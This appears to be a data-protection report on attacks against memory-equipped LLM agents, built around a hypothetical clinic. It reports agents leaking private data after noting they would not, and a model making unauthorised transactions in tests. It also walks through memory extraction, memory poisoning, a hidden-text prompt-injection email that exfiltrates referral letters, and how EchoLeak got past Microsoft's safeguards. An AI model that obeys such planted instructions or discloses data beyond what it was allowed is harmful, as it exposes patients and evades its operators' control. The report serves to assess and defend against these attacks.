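RAG-Thief, an older attack adapted to work through a tool, reached 30.0% on the medical records with 200 triggers, and MEXTRA reached 3.0%. The "unlimited" result required one trigger for every record in the memory, which a popular search tool might get but a rarely used one would not. The figure for 20 triggers also depended on more than 20 requests, because ordinary requests in the same sessions continued the extraction after each trigger.

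A memory that summarised its contents and retrieved them more selectively leaked fewer of the medical records, 55.0% with 200 triggers and 30.5% with 20. Fetching more records at a time increased the leakage. With 200 triggers, the rate rose from about 60% for two records to 90.5% for six.

These results are simulated. The researchers wrote or selected the requests, and in the last row of the table the 200 ordinary requests were on a topic related to the stored instruction. When the requests were less similar to the instruction, the rate was 42.0%. The researchers also tested two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, using their own test data and Mem0 as the memory. Extraction rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%, so the attack does not depend on the researchers' own software. But the tests did not include an organisation's usual controls on outgoing data. *Your LLM Agent Can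 Leak Your Data* (2026) studied a related attack, looking for cases where a model read its session memory and then issued an outgoing request. It notes that success in practice would depend on permission checks that its tests did not cover.

The attack was also easy to notice. With 200 triggers, the medical agent properly answered only 61.5% of users' requests, and the rest ended in an error. A clinic that saw more than a third of its insurance checks fail would have good reason to investigate the supplier.

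If the clinic isolated its records by patient, the supplier could use SPORE to reach only the records of the patient whose insurance the agent was checking. It would have to wait for each patient, but would still get information, such as diagnoses, that it had no reason to receive. A supplier that served many clinics could do this at all of them at once. Gao and colleagues add that where a tool requires the agent to log in on a user's behalf, the attacker can use the login data to identify whose records they are.

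### Slow leakage

The output of both MEXTRA and SPORE looks wrong to anyone who reads it, because whole records appear in a search box or a tool call. Slow leakage is harder to notice. The AEPD calls it "model leakage" and describes it as a gradual loss of information through questions and partial answers that each seem harmless.

Suppose a man wants to know why his neighbour visits the clinic. He emails the clinic to ask which specialist works on Thursdays, and its agent replies that the cardiologist does. A week later he asks whether the 10:00 appointment is free, and learns that a patient has it booked every month. The next Thursday he sees his neighbour arrive at 9:55. None of the emails mentioned her and the agent disclosed no record, but he can now be fairly sure that she is having regular treatment for her heart.

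*Connect the Dots* (2026) calls this approach implicit extraction. The attacker asks ordinary questions, adapts each one to the previous answers and pieces together the underlying documents from paraphrases and fragments. Instructing the model to refuse suspicious requests does not help much, because none of the questions is suspicious.

Sometimes an attacker only wants to know whether a particular document is in the store. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes how to find out with about five questions based on the document's details. The system probably holds the document if its answers contain precise facts from it, and probably does not if it guesses or refuses to answer. Someone with a copy of a referral letter could use this method to find out whether the clinic had received it, and so whether the person named in it was a patient there.

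An agent can also disclose sensitive information without an attacker, by combining facts that are harmless on their own. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents 288 synthetic cases in which several sessions together reveal something sensitive about a user, though no single session does. In one example, the user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A third session contains a public directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list for the appointment, the answer may mention the counselling.

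The researchers ran these cases through six memory systems and had the same language model write the final answers. They told it not to volunteer private facts that the task did not need. It still stated the complete sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when it received the full history of the sessions. (A case counted only if this happened in at least two of three attempts.)

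LangMem had the lowest rate, but this seems to have come mainly from losing information, so it was not clearly better at protecting privacy. It passed on all the necessary details in only 60.2% of attempts, while A-Mem, which had the highest rate, always did. When the details reached the model, the model disclosed the sensitive fact about equally often with both systems, in 13.8% and 14.4% of answers.

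An agent's choices can also reveal private facts. *AgentTell* (2026) examined agents that learned private information while browsing the web for a user. In 1,383 sessions the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the information, but in 784 of them (57%) it leaked the information anyway. One agent noted that it was moving to a new website without sharing which subscription the user had. It then opened the help page for that subscription, which a filter searching outgoing text for private data would not have caught.

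### Storing less and deleting sooner

An attacker cannot extract a record that the agent never stored. The clinic's agent books appointments, so it could work without storing most diagnoses. It might store "needs 40 minutes and a ground-floor room" but not the heart condition or disability that makes these necessary.

Enforcing such a rule is harder. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested a software layer in which a language model compared each new piece of information with the user's policy on what to store. The policies prohibited 96 facts and permitted 1,056. With the layer, the memory later recalled at most 15 of the prohibited facts (15.63%). It recalled 84.47% of the permitted facts, missing about 164. Without the layer, it recalled all the permitted facts, and the researchers had no evidence that it had kept out any of the prohibited ones.

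For the clinic, fixed fields would be more dependable than a model's judgement about what to store. If long-term memory has a field for the length of an appointment but none for the reason, the agent cannot store a diagnosis unless it can also write free text. The wording of incoming messages should not affect what the agent stores. When Jarin and colleagues gave commercial assistants text containing cues such as "remember", the share of personal attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude's rose from 31.3% to 47.0%.

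Wang and colleagues suggest removing identifying details before storage, but warn that this could make past records less useful to the agent. Yang and colleagues' work suggests a narrower option, which is to remove only the clues that connect one session with another. In some of their cases, removing shared codes and other such clues could change whether the model stated the sensitive fact, even though it could still see every individual detail. The clinic could therefore delete booking codes once an appointment is over. It would lose little by doing so, and its remaining records would be harder to combine.

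Expiry limits how much an attacker can steal. If the clinic deleted each patient's record 90 days after their last appointment, an attacker could not extract the records of former patients. The best available indication of the benefit comes from the MEXTRA results for different memory sizes, which suggest that the number of records extracted falls more slowly than the number stored. Expiry therefore works better as an addition to isolation than as a replacement for it.

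Deletion also has to work. Goel and colleagues had users ask five memory systems in everyday language to forget facts that the systems had demonstrably stored. The best one, their own prototype MilaMem, carried out 47% of the requests. Letta carried out 19% and the other three none. One of those three, Mem0, has a deletion function, but the test setup did not make it available to the agent. MilaMem only hid the deleted memories from searches and kept them in a log of everything it had received. Among the commercial assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested, average leakage after full deletion ranged from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT.

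The clinic should therefore not rely on asking its agent to forget someone. Ordinary software can delete records directly from the database by date or patient number. Staff can then check the logs, the backups and any summaries the agent has made from those records.

### Controlling what leaves the memory

Some information has to stay in memory because the agent needs it. To protect this information, Goel and colleagues tested a check during retrieval. A language model reviewed each memory the software fetched and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly required it.

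The test used 729 tasks in which some personal details were appropriate to share and others were not. The check reduced the share of tasks with at least one leak from 57.61% to 31.82%. The share of helpful answers fell by 4.8 percentage points, to 70.10%. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.86% to 45.95%, the highest of any system tested. For a clinic, the reduction in leaks justifies the loss of helpfulness, but nearly a third of tasks still had a leak. The tasks also included no attacker trying to deceive the checking model, and each memory belonged to a single user.

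Gao and colleagues tested defences against an attacker. Adding instructions that forbade the model to transmit private data cut SPORE's extraction rate on the medical records from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having a second language model screen the tool's answers for hidden instructions cut it to 54.0%. The same two defences cut RAG-Thief's rate from 30.0% to 1.5% and 10.0% respectively. If the clinic had tested its defences only with RAG-Thief, it would have thought the added instructions were almost completely effective, although SPORE would still have extracted 65 of 200 records. SPORE does better partly because an automated search refines its wording until the model complies.

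Filtering tool parameters, the details that the agent sends with each tool call, does not require recognising an attack. The AEPD recommends rigid formats for these parameters. For the clinic's insurance check, ordinary software could take the name, date of birth and policy number from the record of the patient concerned, and the model would decide only whether to request a check. The supplier could still return cues, and the agent might still fetch records in response, but the next request would have no field for sending those records unless the format included a free-text field, such as "additional information".

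Gao and colleagues did not test this measure, so it has no extraction rate to compare with the others. The argument for it is that SPORE works only if the model writes retrieved records into a call. They also propose a related measure, again untested, that would extend memory isolation to tools: each tool could trigger the retrieval of only those records it is authorised to receive.

Email is harder to restrict because a reply has to answer whatever the patient asked. The clinic could use fixed templates for appointment confirmations and changes, which probably make up most of its messages, and have a receptionist check the rest. A filter that looked only for identification numbers would miss the more harmful disclosures. In Jarin and colleagues' email test, Gemini leaked only about 10% of identifiers such as identity document numbers, but the data that reached the recipient included a miscarriage,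 heavy drinking and a family's rejection of a gay son or daughter.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) argues for testing every output that an outsider can observe, because an attacker can recover stored data from any of them. The clinic therefore needs to check all such outputs for leaks, including tool calls and shared calendar entries as well as emails.

None of these filters would stop the man who asked about Thursdays, because every reply he received was acceptable. Detecting him requires query correlation, or comparing requests over time to find those that are revealing when combined. The AEPD recommends it, along with monitoring long-term patterns, but gives no figures for how well it works.

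Some attacks would be easy to detect in this way. A patient might email the clinic twice a month, so 30 messages in a week from one address would stand out. An attacker could avoid a simple limit by using 30 addresses or spreading the messages over a year. To detect SPORE, the clinic would have to monitor calls to the insurance-check tool instead of messages from each sender. An appointment normally needs one check, while the attack needs several calls in a row. Allowing only one check per email would slow the extraction, but an instruction left in memory could resume it with the next email.

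To detect slow leakage, the software would have to group requests by the patient they concern, so that questions from several senders about the same Thursday appointment appeared together. This would require the clinic to keep a history of who had asked about whom, which is itself sensitive personal data. The clinic would have to restrict access to that history and delete it on a schedule, like the rest of the agent's memory.

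## Planting false content in an agent's memory

Anyone who can email the clinic can influence what its agent stores, as well as what it retrieves. Memory poisoning means placing false facts or hidden instructions in an agent's memory so that they affect its later behaviour. A poisoned memory can affect an appointment months later, in a session the attacker has no part in, whereas a malicious email that leaves nothing in memory can do harm only while the agent is handling it.

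### From an email to a later decision

Suppose someone emails the clinic in a patient's name and falsely claims that tests have ruled out her allergy to the contrast dye used in heart scans. The email can do harm only if the agent writes the claim to long-term memory, retrieves it later and then uses it, which are the three stages that *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes.

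Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which outside content gets written:

- The content asks the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys as if its user had asked.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save relevant information, and the model decides that the content qualifies. The false allergy claim could enter this way without asking for anything.
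- The agent summarises a long session into memory. Models tend to treat repeated claims as important, so an attacker can repeat a claim in a document or across several messages. The attacker can also make the text long enough to trigger the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, including any step that came from a manipulated tool result.

The memory software often rewrites what it stores, so a false claim can persist even if its original wording doesn't. The clinic's agent might shorten the email to "no contrast allergy", which is easier to retrieve than the original and no longer shows who sent it.

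In most systems, the planted entry has no effect until a later input is close enough in meaning to retrieve it, such as a request to book a heart scan. Some agents load entries without a match. For example, Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, loads its stored memory at the start of every session.

When the patient's cardiologist requests a scan, the model reads the false entry alongside the genuine ones and tells the scanning department that the patient has no allergies. The agent may then store a record of the booking that seems to confirm the false entry. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls this propagation and reports it in all five memory systems tested.

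### Three aims

The allergy email plants a false fact about a person. It contains no instruction, and nothing in its wording distinguishes it from an honest update.

An attacker may instead plant an instruction that takes effect later, for example when a particular patient asks for a referral. Until then the agent behaves normally, so a test soon after the attack would find nothing wrong. SPORE, the extraction attack that works through a tool, uses such an instruction to resume during unrelated requests.

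The third aim is to plant a standing instruction that keeps sending data out. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that stores this preference could leak every later invoice, whereas one without memory might leak only one. The security company Radware announced a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent. Radware said it could let attackers persist in the agent's memory and send out business data without any action by the user. According to SecurityWeek, Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in September 2025 and a fix followed on 16 December.

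### Planting records as an ordinary user

*AgentPoison* (2024), the first well-known experiment, assumed that the attacker had direct access to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker planted records there that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger. With fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a healthcare agent. Direct access is a large advantage, however, and an attacker who already has it can do harm in easier ways.

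*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that does not assume the attacker can edit the agent's memory directly. The agent's users share one memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. In the medical version, the attacker tries to make the agent answer questions about patient A with patient B's data.

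The attacker first asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent follows the explanation and stores the question with its own reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, each with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples, so it needs less prompting each time. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these entries and copies the reasoning.

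Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, usually mixing 15 attack requests with 50 genuine ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests produced the attacker's result. This second rate was 57.0% for attacks that swapped patients and 90.0% for attacks that swapped medications.

### A memory full of genuine records

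The main objection to these results is that a real agent's memory would contain many more genuine records, which would compete with the planted ones for retrieval. Dong and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. When they raised the number of genuine requests from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. For swapping medications it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for shopping it barely changed.

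Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall in success rates. When the agent's memory started empty, their version of MINJA succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against a small Llama model. With only six genuine records in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates were about 7% and 0%. The rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three. The experiment used only one pair of patients, so it is weak evidence about real hospitals, although the direction of the effect is plausible.

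Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a larger test with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. They added malicious text to a single tool result in an agent's first session and gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's goals included sending a particular email and transferring $10. In one version, a second model had tuned the malicious text to the memory system. In another, the memory already held about 48 sessions of genuine conversation, and the tasks came from several areas of work instead of one.

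| Memory system | Later tasks affected, plain text | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Later tasks affected, memory with genuine history | Task series affected at least once, memory with genuine history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

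The mix of tasks explains part of the fall in the fourth column, but every system also did better with the genuine history than without it on the same mix. The last column matters more for the clinic, because an attacker who wants a single email sent or payment made needs to succeed only once. With Memora, the attack succeeded in only about one task in 19, but it succeeded at least once in almost half of the series.

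Genuine records give much less protection when the attacker can predict what the agent will look up. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) took 120 questions about long chat histories and added three short exchanges to each history that stated a wrong answer in wording close to the question. The false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and contained no instructions. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and a false exchange ranked first in retrieval for every question.

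The memories in this test were far from empty, with about 250 genuine exchanges in each history. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which is a strong assumption for a general assistant but a reasonable one for the clinic, because its agent will predictably look up patients' insurers, allergies and appointment times.

### Agents that remember more

The agent's design also affects the risk. Dash, Ge and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on Hermes and on OpenClaw, using the same model for both. OpenClaw is a personal agent that searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Malicious content entered memory in 66.67% of cases on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw. Stored content then influenced a related request in a later session 64.70% of the time on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success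 rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. In many of the cases, the researchers put the content directly into the model's input, labelled as external, so the rates may differ when an agent fetches it through a tool.

A high success rate at one stage of an attack can be misleading. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, got GPT-5.5 to store false memories about its user in up to 99.8% of attempts. Across the models they tested, false memories that were retrieved led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, but that range excludes cases where retrieval failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that success across all the stages depended strongly on the model and the memory software.

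### Companies planting recommendations

Memory poisoning already happens outside laboratories, and ordinary businesses are among those doing it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the companies offered health or financial services. Free software for building such buttons was openly available and marketed as a way to get websites cited more often.

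Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many changed an assistant's memory or advice. It says it protects Copilot by filtering out known attack patterns, separating users' instructions from external content, and monitoring continuously. Users can also view and delete saved memories or turn the memory feature off. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. It describes the protections as still evolving, so the problem may not be fully fixed.

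If a receptionist at the clinic clicked such a button on a medical supplier's website, the assistant might favour that supplier for months. The receptionist would have little reason to connect the advice with the click.

### Integrity and accuracy

The false allergy entry damages the integrity of the patient's data, so it can be a personal data breach even without a leak. Although the attacker only added an entry and left the existing ones intact, the record as a whole now misrepresents her health, and the agent acts on it. In Karunanidhi's test, too, the correct entries were still in the database while the agent gave wrong answers or none. The clinic could not show that its data were sound just by checking that the original entries were still there.

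The objection is stronger for a planted entry that contains no personal data, such as a preference for one supplier. Such an entry would still be a security weakness under Article 32, but it would become a personal data breach only if it compromised personal data, as a standing instruction to forward patients' invoices would.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR separately requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This applies however the error arose, so it also covers errors the model makes by misunderstanding an honest email. The patient has a right to have the entry corrected, but she can't use that right if she doesn't know the entry exists. Infringements of the accuracy principle are subject to the higher of the GDPR's two maximum fines.

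### Recording where entries came from

Provenance is a record of where each memory came from, such as a member of staff, a patient's email or a supplier's tool. Software can use it to rank entries, and Karunanidhi tested this on a product made by the author's own company. In simplified form, the ranking rule was

score = a × similarity to the request + b × trust in the source

Trust was 0.7 for the genuine conversations and 0 for material from untrusted channels. A planted entry ranks above a genuine one if its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × b / a, where a is the weight on similarity and b the weight on trust. With the product's default settings (a = 0.60, b = 0.15), this threshold was 0.175. The planted entries had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions. Accuracy was 31.7% with the defence and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

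Giving more weight to the source (a = 0.45, b = 0.35) raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. The extra weight also had a drawback. When Karunanidhi removed the false entries and marked the genuine answers as coming from an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2% because the software no longer retrieved any of those answers.

This would be a serious problem for the clinic, since most of what patients tell it arrives by email. If its software ranked emailed information this low, the agent would ignore real changes of insurer as well as false ones. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved entries that can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested the idea. The clinic could also use an entry's source to decide what the entry may affect. An emailed entry could supply a preferred appointment time, for example, while information about allergies would have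 to come from the main patient record. Staff would have to confirm some changes by hand, but the agent could still use the rest of what patients write.

The label also has to be kept when the agent rewrites the content. If the agent summarises an email and the software labels the summary as the agent's own work, a stranger's claim gains undeserved trust. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) therefore applies the original source's trust level to anything derived from it. It also found that judging trust from the content alone is easy to exploit, because a confidently worded falsehood scores well. Even careful labelling would miss the "Summarize with AI" links, where the planted instruction arrives as part of the user's own request.

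### Checking before writing

Checking content before it is saved to memory can catch commands more easily than false facts. A filter that sees only the text cannot verify, for example, how many allergies a patient has. Of four filters that Dash, Ge and colleagues tested, the best, PromptArmor, detected 84.44% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as an explicit request to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless content. In Karunanidhi's test, the product's own filter stopped none of the 360 false exchanges, although it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test.

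Stricter checks can make the memory useless. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help score how trustworthy each new entry was. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 entries the maximum score and accepted them all, though 54 were malicious. Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked GPT-4o to flag any request that might be risky. It caught 123 of 135 attack requests in the patient-swapping test but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

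For the clinic, comparing new entries with a reliable record would work better than judging their wording. Ordinary software could reject an entry that contradicted the main patient record, or hold it until a receptionist had called the patient. This would have stopped the false allergy claim. It would also delay genuine updates, and it cannot help with facts the clinic has not recorded elsewhere, such as a patient's preference for morning appointments.

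### Expiry, separation and switching memory off

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do harm, but as Dong and colleagues point out, it does little against an attacker who acts shortly before the victim's request. It can also fail when the agent copies a planted entry, because each copy has a new date, so the clinic would have to count from the date of the original source. The clinic would also lose useful information, and patients would have to repeat their preferences. Deleting genuine entries could help an attacker, because planted entries would have less competition, but that is a poor reason to keep health data, given how little protection 250 genuine exchanges offered in Karunanidhi's test.

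Memory isolation would stop MINJA in its basic form, but Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over the victim's account. At the clinic, forging a patient's email address might be enough. The clinic should also separate its organisational memory, such as booking rules and lists of approved suppliers, from anything patients write. If only staff can change it, a malicious email can damage one patient's record but cannot give the agent a lasting instruction that applies to everyone. The agent would then no longer learn general lessons from individual cases on its own, and staff would have to update the rules themselves, but this is a minor drawback for a clinic with a few dozen booking rules.

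The most reliable protection is to switch off long-term memory for risky tasks, and the AEPD lists disabling storage among its measures. The agent could save nothing while it reads attachments from unknown senders, so that no false content from them is stored. It could also rely on the main patient record instead of stored memories when it sends health data to an outside organisation or changes a patient's contact details, so that an entry planted earlier cannot influence those actions. The agent would lose its knowledge of past cases and preferences for those tasks, but it does not need either to send a referral letter to the right address.

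## Hijacking an agent's actions

Hijacking an agent means making it use its own permissions for an attacker's purpose. The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has access to the clinic's mailbox and calendar. Switching off long-term memory does not protect the clinic from an email that causes harm while the agent is handling it.

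### From a message to an action

Suppose an attacker emails the clinic in the name of one of its patients. The attack could proceed as follows:

1. The email asks the clinic to move an appointment to Friday. Below the request, in white text on a white background, the attacker claims that clinic procedure requires the agent to copy recent referral letters to an outside address.
2. The agent's software puts the whole email into the model's input. The colour of the text makes no difference to the model, but a receptionist who opened the email would see only the request about Friday.
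3. The model treats the hidden sentence as part of the task. It produces one tool call to search the mailbox for referral letters and another to email them to the attacker.
4. The software carries out both calls with the clinic's own access token. The email provider accepts them because the token is valid.
5. The agent moves the appointment and sends a confirmation. A member of staff who checks the calendar finds that the agent did what the patient seemed to want.

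The clinic cannot solve this by telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email, because the agent's job is to act on patients' instructions, such as a request to move an appointment. The model has to decide whether the sender is allowed to request a particular action, and most of its evidence is text that the sender wrote.

Developers have had more success against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, though the two sets of attacks may not have been equally difficult.

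### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and where the computer's billing records were also stored. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave it the name of the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it held permissions from one party while taking instructions from another.

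The clinic's agent is in the same position. Its permissions come from the clinic and some of its instructions come from strangers. Ordinary access control applies a rule like this:

permit the action if the credential is valid and the credential covers the action

Neither condition depends on who wanted the action. When the hijacked agent forwards the referral letters, its token is valid and covers sending email, so the rule permits the action. The email provider's records would show the clinic's own account sending a message, as it does dozens of times a day.

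Engineers could fix the compiler by making it check the user's permissions whenever it used a file name the user had supplied. The compiler received that name separately from everything else, so the name's source was clear. An agent is harder to fix because a language model draws on its entire input to produce a tool call, and nothing in the finished call shows whether the recipient's address came from the clinic's instructions or from the attacker's email. The next section covers some safer designs that keep track of where such information came from.

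The email provider's software treats the forwarding as authorised because the agent had permission to send email. But under the GDPR it is an unauthorised disclosure, because the clinic never decided to give the letters to that recipient. The AEPD accordingly lists prompt injection among the threats that come from unauthorised processing.

### What a hijacked agent can do to personal data

An agent that can change the calendar and manage email can cause every kind of personal data breach, not only a leak.

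| Harm | Example at the clinic | How staff might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The agent emails referral letters to an outsider | The letters are still in the mailbox, so nothing appears to be missing |
| Alteration | It replaces a patient's telephone number, so reminders go to the attacker | The change looks like a routine update until the patient misses an appointment |
| Deletion | It deletes next month's appointments, or the sent emails that would show what it did | Patients arrive without a booking, or an investigator finds a gap |
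| Loss of availability | It sends so many emails that the provider suspends the account | Staff notice at once, but cannot reach patients' messages |

Altering or deleting data could hurt a patient more than leaking it, for example if the patient does not get a heart scan as a result. A clinic that tested its agent only for leaks would miss these risks.

Attackers in organised tests have already caused several of these harms. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists leaks of personal data, data tampering and fraud among the successful attacks. The speaker also warns that a hijacked coding agent could erase a user's home directory. Fraud only partly fits the table, because if an agent pays a false invoice, the clinic loses money but has a personal data breach only if the attack also affects personal data.

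An agent can cause similar harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes tests using deliberately difficult office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra sent data where it should not have in 4.3% of the relevant tests and made unauthorised transactions in 6.8%. If the clinic's agent sends a letter to the wrong person, staff cannot assume that an attacker caused the mistake.

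### Leaks through web addresses

An attacker can steal data through a web address, without having the agent send an email. When a browser opens a web address, it sends most of the address to the website's server, including text after the site's name. If the address ends in a patient's name and diagnosis, whoever runs the server receives both. The attacker only has to get the agent to write such an address and some program to open it.

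In early cases, the attack worked only if the victim clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, encoded in characters that the user could not see. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

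Many applications also load images automatically, so the user does not have to click anything. If an image's address contains stolen data, the application sends that data to the image's server as soon as it displays the agent's answer.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on a commercial product is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can search an organisation's emails and documents to answer an employee's questions. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

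The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee did not need to open it or click on anything. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, it followed the instructions, looked up other data the employee could access and put that data into a web address. The employee's application then requested that address automatically.

Microsoft already had protections against several parts of this attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), a technical analysis of the case, explains how the researchers got past each one.

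| Microsoft's protection | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A filter that looked for injected instructions | The filter did not recognise the email as an attack |
| Software that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The attack wrote its link in a less common notation, which the software missed |
| A list of approved sites from which the application could load content | The attack sent the request to a Microsoft Teams preview service on the list, which passed it on to the attacker's server |

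The last of these is another confused deputy problem. The application would not contact the attacker's server directly, but it trusted the Teams service, which contacted the server on its behalf.

The attack could expose any of the organisation's content that Copilot could reach for that employee. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. Both scores reflect that an attacker needed no account in the organisation and no action by the user. The scores describe the flaw in general, so they do not replace an organisation's own assessment under Article 32. A clinic whose Copilot could search patient correspondence would face a more serious risk than a company that had connected it only to published brochures.

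Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service. The advisory and the researchers' account became public on 11 June 2025. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, so EchoLeak shows only what an attacker could have done. Customers would have had difficulty spotting an attack because the outgoing request went to a Microsoft service, but Microsoft could examine its own systems.

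A customer could not have fixed the flaw and probably could not have found it. The customer could only have decided how much of its data Copilot could search. The clinic therefore has a reason to decide how much of its data a commercial assistant can search before connecting it to patient records, even if the supplier has a good security record.

### From one connected service to the next

Two connections that seem safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the clinic lets its agent read email but not send it, and also gives it a tool for looking up web pages. Looking up a page sends its address to a server, so the agent could read a patient's letter and leak it by putting the text in an address.

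ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail and could browse the web. An email with visually hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

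Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request came from there. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the monitoring software on the organisation's computers. A clinic that inspected all the traffic leaving its own network could have missed the leak.

An attacker can also use an agent's access to one service to get into another that the agent was never meant to reach. Many online services send password-reset links by email. If the clinic's account with a laboratory worked this way, an attacker could request a reset, have the hijacked agent forward the link, and then log in as the clinic to see laboratory results that the agent itself had no permission to open. When the clinic assesses how severe a hijacking is, it therefore has to include every account that someone could recover through the mailbox. A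 hijacked agent may also pass instructions to agents in other organisations, which a later section covers.

### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, an influential test environment from 2024, measured it for agents doing simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Such tests soon became too easy, and by September 2026 OpenAI had dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because its recent models resisted nearly all the attacks in them.

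Large red-teaming contests, which pay people to attack AI models with permission, have produced harder attacks. In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Antares reports in *Actual Status of AI Agents' Safety* that attacks succeeded against nearly all the agents within 10 to 100 attempts. According to Gray Swan, the top five attackers tied at 924 unique successes each, which probably means they had run out of targets.

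Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later contest devoted to indirect prompt injection in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI testing institutes. The attackers aimed to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Concealment matters for data protection because the clinic cannot report or contain a breach that it has not noticed.

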